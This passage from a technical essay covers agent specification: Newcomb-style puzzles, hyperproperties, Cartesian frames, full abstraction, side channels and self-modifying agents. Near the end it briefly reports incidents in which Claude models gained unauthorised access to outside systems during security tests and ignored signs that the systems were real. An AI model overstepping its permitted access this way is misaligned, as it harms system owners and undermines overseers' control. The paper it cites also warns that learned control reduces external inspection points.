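Such an agent takes both boxes. The predictor is harmless in the argument's sense, because it can't push a two-boxer below $1,000, but it is also why two-boxers usually get no more than that. If the winning condition is "receive at least $1,000", two-boxing wins and one-boxing does not. If it is "receive at least $1,000,000", no strategy wins, because one counter-strategy leaves the box empty whatever the agent does. Bloem and colleagues describe the same limitation in synthesis, where the standard method reports such a specification as unrealisable and doesn't look for a system that succeeds when success is possible.

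Adding an assumption reverses the result. Under the specification "if the prediction is accurate, receive at least $1,000,000", one-boxing wins, because if a one-boxer finds the box empty, the prediction was wrong, so the specification is still met. Two-boxing loses to the counter-strategy that leaves the box empty.

This is an unusual assumption, though. When a specification is unrealisable, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute an extra assumption that makes it realisable, and they require that the assumption restrict only the environment. "The room becomes warm after two rounds of heating" meets this requirement, but "The prediction is accurate" does not, because the agent's own choice helps to determine whether it is true. Bloem and colleagues report a similar guideline that the environment must be able to satisfy the assumption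 whatever the system does. A predictor that must fill the box before the choice can do this only by adapting to the particular agent, because no single rule works both for an agent that will take one box and for an agent that will take both. The if-then form would also reward an agent for making the prediction fail, since the specification is satisfied whenever the assumption is false.

### Properties of one play and properties of several

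A single play is enough to check the condition "The prediction is accurate", because the play records what the predictor put in the box and what the agent took. The prediction was accurate if the box was full and the agent took only that box, or if the box was empty and the agent took both.

Computer scientists call such a condition a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. Formally, it is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. A winning condition W is therefore a trace property too. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, study requirements that don't fit this form. One is noninterference, a security requirement that the commands of users with access to secrets must not affect what other users see. Whether a trace is acceptable depends on whether the system also has a trace without those commands that looks the same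 to the other users. Another is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

Clarkson and Schneider call these requirements hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it accepts or rejects a system's traces as a whole. A system that satisfies a hyperproperty may stop satisfying it when some of its possible behaviours are removed, which cannot happen with a trace property. Suppose a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so that the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer narrows the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, it reveals the secret, even though every remaining behaviour was already permitted.

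Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys logical languages for such requirements. Their formulas can refer to several traces at once. For example, a system is observationally deterministic if any two traces with the same public inputs also have the same public outputs:

∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → **G** (o_π ↔ o_π′).

Here π and π′ are traces, l is the public input, o is the public output, and **G** means "at every step". A computer can always check whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a formula of this kind, but each switch between "for all traces" and "there is a trace" makes the check exponentially harder.

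Newcomb's problem also contains a requirement of this form, because the agent must choose without seeing what is in the opaque box. In a game where every move is visible, the modeller has to restrict the agent's strategies so that it makes the same choice in any two plays that differ only in the box's contents. A 99% accuracy rate for the predictor is also a hyperproperty, for the same reason as a mean response time. The requirement that each individual prediction be correct is a trace property.

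### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging* describes another puzzle about prediction, in which the predictor's rule itself relates two plays. Omega, a reliable and completely honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

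Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

on average, and being an agent that refuses is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both tell the agent to refuse. Updateless decision theory, which evaluates a whole policy from the standpoint before any observation, tells it to pay.

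One objection in the comments on Nesov's post is that an agent might instead meet "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega, so it is unclear why anyone should prepare for Omega in particular. The answer depends on how likely each encounter is. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better when p is below about 33%. Defenders of paying reply that in Nesov's problem the agent already knows it is dealing with Omega.

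For specification, the important part is Omega's rule for heads. Suppose a play consists of "heads" followed by no payment. If the agent is one that refuses after tails, Omega has followed its rule. If the agent is one that pays, Omega has broken it. The play is the same in both cases, so no set of individual plays can express the rule. It takes two plays, s and t, of the same agent with Omega:

for all s and t, if the coin lands heads in s and tails in t, then Omega pays in s exactly when the agent pays in t.

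In Newcomb's problem, the agent makes the choice that the predictor foresaw, so the prediction and the choice appear in the same play. But in counterfactual mugging, the coin toss can prevent the predicted choice from taking place. A modeller who removes the tails plays because the coin has landed heads also removes the restriction on Omega, so the remaining plays satisfy the formula whether Omega pays or not.

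Worst-case reasoning again favours refusing, despite its lower average payoff, because an agent that refuses can't lose anything and one that pays may lose $100. The two-play rule can change this. In a symmetric version of the puzzle, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. If a specification assumes that Omega follows this rule, an agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gains nothing. If the specification instead covers every counter-strategy, including one that takes the $100 and pays nothing, refusing has the better guarantee.

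### Winning by playing an equilibrium

The conditions so far depend on whether the agent achieves some fixed result. Economists more often ask whether it did as well as it could have. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) introduced open games to study this question in systems made of parts. An open game is a piece of an economic game with connections to the rest. Its context summarizes everything outside it as what has happened so far and what payoff each possible choice would bring.

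Hedges (2019), in *The game semantics of game theory*, interprets an open game as an interaction between a System and an Environment. The context is the Environment's counter-strategy. The System wins if it plays a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of the players who jointly control it could gain by changing only their own strategy. The Environment aims to prevent this.

With a single player making a single decision, the definition is short. The Environment supplies an observation h and a function k, which gives a payoff for every possible choice y. The player's strategy σ turns the observation into a choice, σ(h), and it wins if

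k(σ(h)) ≥ k(y) for every y.

Hedges points out that no condition on plays can express optimality. Suppose an agent opens the left door and finds $50. It has won if there was $20 behind the right door, and lost if there was $80. The agent never opened the right door, so the play is the same in both cases. Optimality depends on the payoff that another choice would have brought, so the winning condition has to relate Player's strategy to Opponent's. This goes further than Omega's rule in counterfactual mugging, which compares two plays that one strategy can produce, because optimality compares a play with others that the agent's strategy never produces.

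Such a condition also differs from a worst-case guarantee. Hedges notes that in real examples a strategy rarely wins in every context, so it usually makes more sense to ask whether it wins in a given context.

When Hedges combines several decisions, each player's context holds the other players' strategies fixed, as in the standard definition of an equilibrium. Suppose both copies in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate and receive $1,000,000 each. In the first copy's context, the second cooperates whatever the first does, so the first would receive $1,001,000 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore not a winning combination. The only one is mutual defection, at $1,000 each. But deterministic twins cannot produce the outcome this comparison relies on, in which one copy defects and the other cooperates. Hedges also builds a variant with feedback, in which each player's move can depend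 on the other's.

In Newcomb's problem, the winning choice depends on the function k. If k holds the contents of the box fixed, whether full or empty, two-boxing wins. A modeller could instead write a single k that includes the predictor's accuracy, so that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, and then one-boxing wins. Both versions are legitimate contexts for the same open game. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which k describes what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and the modeller has to settle this before either choice can count as winning.

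## Drawing the boundary in a different place

A winning condition applies to an agent, so whoever writes one must first decide what belongs to the agent. This isn't obvious for a software agent, which may keep its memory in a file that other programs can edit or send its calculations to a service that another company runs. Composition lets a modeller draw the agent's boundary around more or less of such a system.

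### A controller and its memory

Suppose a lamp has one button, and each press should turn it on if it was off and off if it was on. The lamp's controller has no memory, so it relies on a one-bit memory cell that starts at 0. On receiving "flip", the cell changes its bit and returns the new value. The controller answers "press" with "flip", "1" with "on" and "0" with "off". Two presses lead to this exchange:

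| Step | Move | Who moves | Boundary around the controller | Boundary around controller and cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | press | person | Opponent | Opponent |
| 2 | flip | controller | Player | hidden |
| 3 | 1 | cell | Opponent | hidden |
| 4 | on | controller | Player | Player |
| 5 | press | person | Opponent | Opponent |
| 6 | flip | controller | Player | hidden |
| 7 | 0 | cell | Opponent | hidden |
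| 8 | off | controller | Player | Player |

When the boundary surrounds only the controller, the cell belongs to the environment, and so does the person who presses the button. Composing the controller with the cell and hiding the moves between them gives a larger agent, which plays "press on press off". The controller's strategy is history-free, but the larger agent's is not, because it answers the same move, "press", first with "on" and then with "off".

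The boundary also affects which specifications the agent meets. Suppose the agent wins if the lamp changes at every press. The larger agent wins against every counter-strategy. The controller alone does not, because the cell is part of its environment and might always return 1, in which case the lamp would never go off. The controller wins only under the assumption that the cell alternates. If the cell breaks, the agent is faulty under the wide boundary, but under the narrow boundary it is correct and its environment has violated the assumption.

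Composing agents makes a larger agent, but its visible moves don't show how to divide it up again. A controller that counted the presses itself and ignored the cell would also play "press on press off".

### Where a language-model agent ends

Agents built on language models have a similar structure. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the learned core, which is the language model, from the runtime that engineers build around it. It calls the boundary between them the "Cartesian cut", by analogy with Descartes's division of mind from body. The core produces text, such as a plan or a request to run a search. The runtime reads the request, runs the search and adds the result to the next prompt. It also stores memories, enforces permissions, and determines when to retry or stop. The core receives information about the runtime's permissions or memories only if the runtime writes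 it into the prompt.

A user who sees only a request and a final answer is observing the composite, while a developer who logs or blocks individual tool calls is working at the inner boundary. They can reach different conclusions about the same model. According to the paper, small changes to prompt templates or memory formats can considerably alter an agent's behaviour on the same task. A test of the whole agent therefore measures the core and the runtime together, and a poor runtime may make a model look less capable than it is.

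Control can also move across the boundary while the interface stays the same. When developers train a model on long sequences of tool use and reward good outcomes, the model can learn which tool to choose, when to stop and how to recover from errors. Engineers previously wrote these rules into the runtime. The paper predicts that this shift will continue, and warns that it leaves developers with fewer places to inspect or restrict the agent from outside. In the lamp example, the equivalent would be a controller that has learned to count presses but still sends "flip" each time. Inspecting or resetting the cell would then no longer affect the lamp.

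Where to draw the outer boundary is a separate question. *Physical AI* (2026) proposes three criteria for agents that act on the physical world: who has the authority to give commands, which outcomes are observable, and how responsibility is divided between the agent and other people or systems. By these criteria, an object usually stays in the environment even while a robot holds it. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues that a language model may become an agent when it can interact with external systems, though this depends heavily on how engineers have integrated its tools.

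### Does agency depend on the frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent always depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices by whoever is asking. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each condition requires such a choice.

- An agent has a boundary. A person with a stick can be one system or two. With a learning algorithm that uses a neural network, the agent could include every layer of the network or only the last few, and quantities such as the optimal policy can change accordingly.
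- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model identifies something as the source depends on which variables the model includes.
- An agent has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets 20°C could have the goal of setting 20°C, and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.
- An agent adapts. A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation. It isn't if adaptation requires responding differently to the same input.

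The claim about boundaries is the least surprising, since a person with a stick and a person without one are different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and base their argument on all four conditions. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency is relative to a frame. Some frames may explain a system's behaviour much better than others, and Abel and colleagues mention explanatory power as one possible way to choose between them. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work.

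*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts the relativity but not the arbitrariness. Its definition of an agent depends on what counts as outside the agent, which details the description ignores, and how far into the future the description extends. These choices are part of specifying the level of description, and the paper compares systems only when the choices match. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the problem of an infinite regress. If an outside agent has to separate a system from its surroundings, something else has to separate that agent from its own surroundings, and so on. The paper notes that a system which determined its own boundary would avoid the regress, although the paper's model concerns how actions begin. The regress matters to a theory of what agents really are, but it matters less to an engineer writing a specification, who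 has already chosen the system.

### Cartesian frames

For the boundary, a mathematical definition has existed since 2020, when Scott Garrabrant, one of the two authors of *Embedded Agency*, introduced Cartesian frames. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple

C = (A, E, ·), with · : A × E → W.

A is the set of options for the agent, E is the set of options for the environment, and a · e is the world that results from the agent's option a and the environment's option e. A finite frame is a table with a row for each option in A and a column for each option in E. Garrabrant's talk *Cartesian Frames* (2020) uses the example of an agent that knows the weather and decides whether to carry an umbrella:

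| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry an umbrella | ur | us |
| Never carry one | nr | ns |
| Carry one only in rain | ur | ns |
| Carry one only in sun | nr | us |

In the entries, u means umbrella, n means no umbrella, r means rain and s means sun. An agent that doesn't know the weather has only the first two rows. Each row is a complete way for the agent to be, so "carry an umbrella only in rain" is a single option. A frame does not specify which row the agent will or should take.

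The definition has no inputs or outputs, but Garrabrant derives counterparts to them from the table. Let S be a set of worlds, such as those in which it rains.

- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can observe S if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row that carries out the policy "if S, do as a₀; otherwise, do as a₁".

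The last condition requires the new row to match a₀ in every column where the new row's own entry is in S, and a₁ in every other column. The agent in the table can observe rain. For example, combining "always" when it rains with "never" when it doesn't gives the third row. The agent with only two rows has no such row, so it can't observe rain. Both agents control whether they carry an umbrella.

No agent can both control and observe the same set S if the environment has at least one option. Suppose some column e contains an entry a₀ · e inside S and an entry a₁ · e outside it. If the agent could observe S, it would have a row for "if S, do as a₁; otherwise, do as a₀". If that row's entry in column e were inside S, it would have to equal a₁ · e, which is outside. If it were outside S, it would have to equal a₀ · e, which is inside. Both are impossible, so when S is observable, every column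 lies entirely inside or entirely outside S. But if the agent controls S, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside, so every column has entries both inside and outside S.

This definition of control is hard to satisfy. Garrabrant adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every row in that column leads to the same world m. Any set the agent can ensure must now contain m, and any set it can prevent must exclude m. No set can do both, so the agent controls nothing, although it can still ensure that it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor.

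### Morphisms and linear logic

A morphism connects two frames. If C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) are frames over the same worlds, a morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

Garrabrant describes a morphism from C to D as an interface through which C's agent can interact with D's environment. The function g translates options of C's agent into options of D's agent, and h translates options of D's environment into options of C's environment. For any option of C's agent and any option of D's environment, translating either one must lead to the same world. If there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent is at least as strong as C's. For instance, there is a morphism from the two-row umbrella frame to the four-row frame, which sends each row and column to the one with the same name. There is none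 in the other direction, because the two-row frame has no row that gives ur in rain and ns in sun.

Mathematicians already had a name for these tables. A Chu space over W consists of two sets and a function that assigns an element of W to each pair, so Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces with an interpretation about agency. Chu spaces have operations that correspond to those of linear logic, the logic behind Blass's games. The compilation *cartesian frames definitions* gives these, among others:

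| Operation | The agent picks | The environment picks |
|---|---|---|
| C* (dual) | an option from E | an option from A |
| C ⊕ D (sum) | an option from A or from B | one from E and one from F |
| C & D (product) | one from A and one from B | an option from E or from F |
| C ⊗ D (tensor) | one from A and one from B | a morphism from C to D* |
| C ⊸ D | a morphism from C to D | one from A and one from F |

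The dual swaps agent and environment, as reversing the labels does in a game. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates the sum and the product with a supervisor that can take over one of two robots. In the sum, the supervisor chooses which robot, while in the product, something in its environment, such as a human operator, chooses. The supervisor in the product therefore needs a plan for each robot.

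The four-row umbrella frame is also a product. One factor has only the rain column and the other only the sun column, and each has two rows, "umbrella" and "none". Since the environment picks the weather, the agent needs a choice for each kind of weather, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rows. Observing the weather thus amounts to choosing separately for rain and sun.

The tensor describes two agents working as a team. Each of the environment's options is a morphism, because each agent is part of the other's surroundings and the two must end up in the same world. The operation ⊸ resembles the game A ⊸ B, in which Player serves one side and is a client of the other. In C ⊸ D, the agent provides the interface, and the environment provides an agent for C and surroundings for D.

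### From a game to a frame

Any interaction game gives a frame. Its rows are Player's strategies, its columns are Opponent's counter-strategies, and each entry is the one play that the two determine. Suppose Opponent announces "rain" or "sun" and Player replies "umbrella" or "none". If both sides always move, the frame has four rows and two columns and is the umbrella table above. If either side may also stay silent, it has nine rows and three columns.

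Suppose instead that Player moves first and Opponent chooses the weather after seeing the umbrella. There are now two rows and four columns, because Opponent can also choose "rain exactly when there is an umbrella" or the reverse. Player no longer observes the weather, since each of these columns contains both rain and sun.

The frame does not record the order of moves, because its definition treats worlds as labels with no internal structure. The play "rain umbrella" is one of four such worlds. The pattern of the table preserves some of the order, as the two versions of the umbrella game show. But if neither side sees the other's move, the table has two rows and two columns whichever side goes first.

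Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) treats this loss as an advantage. The usual agent-environment loop takes actions, observations and time as basic. Garrabrant wants to derive them instead, so that they depend less on exactly where someone draws the boundary. An agent can't observe what it controls, so the table still contains a hint of time order, in which what the agent can observe must come before what it can control.

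This hint is too coarse for an agent that learns as it goes. Suppose the agent opens or closes a window, then sees the weather, then decides about the umbrella. It can't observe the weather in the frame for the whole game, because that would require a row such as "if it rains, have closed the window; otherwise, have opened it". If we treat the window decision as part of the environment, the agent can observe the weather in the frame for its remaining decisions.

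A frame also gives identical rows to two policies that differ only in their replies to histories that neither would ever produce. Garrabrant and colleagues regard frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns, because duplicates don't change what the agent can bring about.

### Moving the line inside a frame

Garrabrant and colleagues define four ways to change a frame. *Committing* deletes rows, and *assuming* deletes columns. *Externalising* transfers part of the agent's choice to the environment, and *internalising* transfers part of the environment's choice to the agent.

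The last two move the boundary. Suppose three things together determine the world:

f : X × Y × Z → W.

In the lamp example, X is the set of possible controllers, Y the set of possible cells, Z the set of possible people at the button, and W the set of full exchanges. A frame with agent X and environment Y × Z puts the boundary around the controller, while one with agent X × Y and environment Z puts it around the controller and the cell. Both frames use the same function f and differ only in how they group its arguments.

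Hiding the moves between controller and cell is a separate step. Garrabrant and colleagues call one set of worlds a coarse version of another if it merges worlds that differ only in some detail. Here, the coarse version merges all exchanges with the same visible moves, so combinations of controller and cell that look alike from outside have identical rows. Composition therefore corresponds to internalising the cell, coarsening the worlds, and deleting duplicate rows.

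The definitions do not require a regrouping to be sensible. Internalising the weather in the umbrella frame lets the agent pick any of ur, us, nr and ns, and leaves the environment with only one option. This is a legitimate frame, but it no longer models a person with an umbrella.

### Newcomb's problem as a frame

Garrabrant and colleagues use Newcomb's problem to introduce their tables. The agent's options are to take one box or both, and the environment's are to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. The entries are the same four payoffs as before. The function · must give a world for every pair of options, so the table includes the two combinations in which the predictor is wrong.

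Assuming that the predictor is accurate doesn't help. Assuming a set of worlds means keeping only the columns that lie entirely inside it. The "full" column includes a two-boxer with a full box, and the "empty" column includes a one-boxer with an empty box, so the assumption deletes both columns and leaves the environment with no options. Committing to accuracy likewise deletes both rows. We can delete only whole rows and columns from a frame, but making the predictor accurate requires deleting two individual entries on a diagonal.

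A modeller can get further by letting the contents depend on the agent's row. The environment's options are then rules for filling the box:

| | Always full | Always empty | Full only for a one-boxer | Full only for a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The third column represents the accurate predictor. If the modeller assumes that column alone, one-boxing pays more than two-boxing, as it did when the payoff function k included the predictor's accuracy. This method can't represent a predictor with 99% accuracy, because frames contain no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding them to future work.

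Columns of this kind had already appeared, as a nuisance, in Garrabrant's *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* (2020), which considers Alice and Bob in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice can cooperate or defect. Summing the frame in which she has committed to cooperating and the frame in which she has committed to defecting gives her original frame with two extra columns, in which Bob copies her move or does the opposite. Garrabrant calls these columns spurious because Bob can't see Alice's move, and adds that they would be correct if he could.

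But if Bob is a copy of Alice, the copying column is correct even though he sees nothing. The table is the same whether Bob runs the same program as Alice or watches and imitates her, so it doesn't distinguish logical from causal dependence. Garrabrant's remedy for spurious columns allows a modeller to delete columns from the sum only if all four outcomes of the dilemma remain possible. Seven tables pass this test. The twins' frame, which has only the copying column, fails because it contains just mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the modeller has to assume that column separately.

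Moving the boundary in the original Newcomb frame gives the same result. Internalising the contents of the box gives the agent four options, each combining a choice with a full or an empty box. Committing to the two options in which choice and contents match leaves the same two payoffs as the accurate predictor's column. The predictor's output is now part of the agent, so the agent controls whether the box is full. It therefore can't also observe whether it is, which is consistent with the box being opaque.

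Nothing in the original frame indicates that this is the right place for the boundary. The same two steps can be applied to the parasite that makes its hosts both ill and fond of cats. If the modeller internalises the infection and then commits to the options in which the agent pets a kitten exactly when it is infected, the agent can ensure its health by leaving the kitten alone. This is bad advice, so with frames too, the modeller has to specify separately why petting and infection are correlated.

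## What the interface leaves out: side channels, self-modification and limited size

Wherever a modeller draws the agent's boundary, the game needs a list of the moves that can cross it. When the agent is a physical machine, this list tends to omit things such as how long the agent takes to reply, how much power its processor draws, and whether other programs may be able to read or edit its files. These omissions can occur even if nothing in the environment predicts the agent. Programming-language theorists met a version of this problem when they found that whether two programs are equivalent depends on what surrounds them.

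### Two programs for "and"

Suppose two programs compute the "and" of two truth values, and each reads both inputs before answering. One requests the left input first, and the other requests the right first. If the left input is true and the right is false, the plays are as follows.

| Who moves | Left-first program | Right-first program |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | requests the result | requests the result |
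| Program | requests the left input | requests the right input |
| Environment | true | false |
| Program | requests the right input | requests the left input |
| Environment | false | true |
| Program | false | false |

The programs agree on every pair of inputs, and if either input is ⊥, neither program answers. *Playful, streamlike computation* (Curien, 2002) describes the same kind of pair for "or".

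In PCF, an input can only return a value or run forever, so replacing the left-first program with the right-first one never changes the result of a larger PCF program. But if the surrounding program can store values in memory, its result can depend on which one it uses. For example, if the left input sets a variable x to 1 before returning its value, and the right input sets x to 2, then x ends up as 2 after the left-first program runs and 1 after the right-first program runs.

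Control operators, which let a program abandon a calculation, also reveal the order of evaluation. *Fully Abstract Semantics for Observably Sequential Languages* (Cartwright, Curien and Felleisen, 1994) uses two addition procedures that evaluate their arguments in opposite orders. If the left argument produces error 1 and the right argument produces error 2, the result is the error from whichever argument the procedure evaluates first. An operator called *catch* lets the surrounding program turn this information into a number and act on it. PCF has neither errors nor *catch*, so only someone who reads the program text can distinguish the two procedures.

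### Full abstraction

A context C[ ] is a program with a hole in it, and C[M] is the program you get by filling the hole with M. Two programs M and N are observationally equivalent if, for every context C and every value v, C[M] returns v exactly when C[N] does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robin Milner, who defined full abstraction in 1975, treated a context as one of a computing agent's possible environments. "For every context" therefore plays the same role here as "against every counter-strategy" does in a specification. Allowing more contexts leaves fewer programs equivalent.

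A model is fully abstract for a class of contexts if it gives two programs the same meaning exactly when no context in the class can tell them apart. A table of inputs and outputs is too coarse for contexts with memory, because it gives both versions of "and" the same meaning.

A model can also be too fine. For each number i, Cartwright and colleagues define a procedure pᵢ that takes a function f of two truth values. It returns i if f(⊥, false) and f(false, ⊥) are both false and f(true, true) is true, and otherwise runs forever. A PCF function that ignores its inputs can't meet all three conditions. One that uses them must evaluate one input first, and runs forever if that input is ⊥. So every pᵢ runs forever on every function that PCF can define. But the standard mathematical model of PCF also contains "parallel and", which evaluates both inputs at once and meets all three conditions. Given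 this function, p₁ returns 1 and p₂ returns 2, so the model gives them different meanings, although no PCF context can separate them.

Basic interaction games also distinguish programs that are equivalent in PCF, since the two versions of "and" are different strategies. Ghica (2019) notes in *The far side of the cube* that game models of PCF need an additional step, which merges strategies that behave alike in every context. Idealised Algol adds stored variables to PCF, and its game model doesn't need this step.

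Ghica also describes how the rules of the game depend on the language. PCF strategies must be innocent and obey "bracketing", the rule that a player answers the most recent open request first. Dropping innocence gives a model for stored variables, and dropping bracketing gives one for control operators. The simplest language has the most complicated model because the model must exclude all the behaviour that the language can't express.

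Jaber and Murawski (2021), in *Complete trace models of state and control*, vary only the contexts. The programs under test can use every feature of a rich language, while their contexts may or may not be able to store functions in memory, and may or may not have control operators. This gives four classes of contexts, and each needs its own fully abstract model. When contexts can observe more, they can distinguish programs that the old model treated as identical, so that model is no longer fully abstract.

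### Side channels as unlisted moves

A guarantee that an agent wins against every counter-strategy likewise covers only counter-strategies that use the game's moves. A side channel is a physical influence that the game doesn't include as a move. It can let Opponent do something new, such as write to the agent's memory, or respond to something new, such as how long a reply takes.

Suppose two programs check a four-digit code. One compares all four digits before it answers "yes" or "no", and the other stops at the first wrong digit. If the only moves are guesses and answers, the two programs have the same strategy, and an intruder with 100 guesses has a 1% chance of finding a randomly chosen code. But if the intruder can also measure time, they can tell from the second program's delay how many digits were right before the first mistake. They can then find the digits one at a time, with at most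 40 guesses.

Slot games make time visible by adding a move, called a token, for each clock tick. *Slot Games for Detecting Timing Leaks of Programs* uses them to check a timed form of noninterference, which requires runs that differ only in secret inputs to have the same public outputs and timing. A modeller could treat energy the same way, with a move for each unit the agent consumes.

Another response is to prevent the extra moves. *Modular, Fully-abstract Compilation by Approximate Back-translation* (2017) considers compilers that translate a program into a lower-level language. Attackers working at the lower level may be able to read or write the program's private memory, or inspect and modify its functions. A fully abstract compiler produces code that limits them to attacks they could also have made in the original language.

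This standard is demanding because small differences can matter. *A categorical approach to secure compilation* (2020) compares two loops that set a variable x to 0, one running while x is nonzero and the other while 2x is nonzero. The loops are equivalent unless attackers can observe labels attached to the steps of execution. The paper then adds a sandbox to help hide this information.

*A System-Level Game Semantics* (Ghica and Tzevelekos, 2012) instead removes the rules that restrict Opponent, who may play any move at any time but doesn't learn Player's secret moves. The model is for a small C-like language, and it includes attacks that are possible on a real system but that no program in the language could carry out. This is closer to an embedded agent's situation, although the agent still needs somewhere to keep its secrets.

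The list of moves can also be wrong about what the agent itself can do. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for disregarding evidence that the systems were real.

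### One added move

A winning strategy can fail when the game allows one more move, as in the example of the lamp that should change at every press. When the memory cell is inside the boundary, an agent that uses the cell and an agent that counts the presses itself have the same strategy. That strategy wins against every counter-strategy.

Now add a move called "clear", with which Opponent sets the cell to 0. The cell acknowledges this with "done", without involving the controller.

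| Opponent's move | Agent that uses the cell | Agent that counts |
|---|---|---|
| press | on | on |
| clear | done | done |
| press | on | off |

At the second press, the first agent finds 0 in the cell, flips it to 1 and answers "on". The lamp was already on, so this agent loses, while the agent that keeps a count still wins. No play in the original strategy includes "clear", so the proof that the strategy wins can't show which agent will still win once that move is allowed. The modeller has to examine how each agent works to find out.

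The counting agent is safe only because Opponent can't change its count. If Opponent can overwrite everything the agent remembers, again without the agent's program running in between, no deterministic agent wins unless it can see the lamp. After the first press turns the lamp on, one counter-strategy restores the agent's memory to what it was before that press. The agent then runs the same program with the same memory, so it gives the same answer, "on". Opponent doesn't have to read the memory to do this, because a winning agent must beat every counter-strategy, including one that happens to write the right contents.

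### Self-modification

An agent's program is also stored in memory, so it can be overwritten. If Player is the program, no counter-strategy can overwrite it. But the modeller can widen the boundary and make Player the machine that runs whatever program is in its memory. Loading a new program is then a move, like "clear", that changes what the machine does next without changing its strategy.

Self-modification is even easier to describe from outside. An agent that runs program p for ten rounds and then replaces it with q has the strategy of following p for ten rounds and q afterwards. A game can therefore represent an agent that rewrites itself, as long as some rule for running programs stays fixed. But the guarantee must now hold for the machine that runs the programs, which can be much harder to achieve, because if Opponent can load any program at any time, the machine can win only if every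 program wins.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped even the assumption of a fixed machine, in a framework they called space-time embedded intelligence. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, the environment may produce a new agent at each step, both its program and the hardware that runs it. A history is therefore a sequence of agents, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, with no separate actions or observations. A function ρ gives the probability of each possible next agent, given the sequence so far, and a utility function measures how good the sequence is. The problem is to choose the first agent, π₁, that maximizes expected total utility.

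In game terms, the designer makes one move and the environment makes all the rest. This allows for every kind of damage, copying and editing, but it puts all the difficulty into ρ. Orseau and Ring acknowledged that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that the framework gives no way to infer ρ from an agent's observations. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

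### AIXI with its own actions in the model

Wyeth and Hutter study a smaller change to AIXI. The programs in the original take the agent's actions as input and produce its perceptions. In their "joint AIXI", the programs produce the whole record of actions (a) and perceptions (e), a₁e₁a₂e₂ …, so the same rules can explain both what the agent does and what it sees.

This removes an assumption that interaction games also make. A modeller could give each combination of a policy π and an environment ν the weight

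2^(−K(π)) × 2^(−K(ν)),

where K is the length of the shortest description. The product treats policy and environment as independent, as composition does with a strategy and a counter-strategy. Wyeth and Hutter show that with these weights, the agent's beliefs about its environment are essentially those of ordinary AIXI. Joint AIXI allows the two to be connected. Its own action then counts as evidence about the world, because it raises the weight of every hypothesis that predicted the action. Wyeth and Hutter compare this with evidential decision theory.

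Researchers had generally assumed that such an agent would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter looked for a proof. Their environment returns each action bit as the next perception, so that eₜ = aₜ. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to all the correct perceptions so far falls towards zero, whereas for ordinary AIXI this probability never falls below some positive constant.

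Joint AIXI may still learn to behave well, because its own policy might never produce the sequence that causes the failure. No computer program can generate that sequence, and the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it is difficult to guarantee anything about those choices.

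A partial repair is to rescale the probabilities that joint AIXI assigns to the next symbol so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. With it, the agent learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. It is an open question whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

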